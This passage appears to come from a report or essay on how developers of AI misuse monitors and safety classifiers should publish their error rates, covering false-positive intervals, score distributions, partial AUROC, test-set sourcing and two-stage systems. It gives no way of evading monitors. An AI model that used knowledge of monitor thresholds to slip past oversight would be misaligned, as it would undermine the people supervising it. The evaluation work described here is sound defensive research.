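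The intervals matter most in the bottom row. The FPR there is estimated from a single false alarm, so precision at a base rate of 0.01% could be anywhere from 8% to 95%. A reader who saw only the 33% estimate might be far too confident in this threshold.

The report should also give the distribution of scores in each class, ideally as a file with the score and true class of every test case. Users can then try thresholds that the developer did not tabulate and estimate the likelihood ratio near their preferred threshold. A summary measure helps only if it covers the part of the ROC curve where the classifier will operate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a version of the AUROC that covers FPRs from 0.1% to 10%. This range suits a first stage that sends 5% or 10% of traffic to the next stage, but a final classifier that refuses 0.05% of traffic operates below it.

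Readers also need to know how the developer gathered the positives and negatives. For its latest misuse monitor, OpenAI combined borderline or possibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but the monitor's FPR on it may be much higher than on ordinary conversations. Kramár and colleagues report separate error rates for ordinary prompts and harmless security questions, so users can weight the rates to match their own traffic.

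For a two-stage system, the report should give the share of ordinary traffic that reaches the second stage, and the second stage's TPR and FPR on the cases the first stage flagged. These figures change if a user changes the first threshold, so the most useful data would be both stages' scores for every test case.
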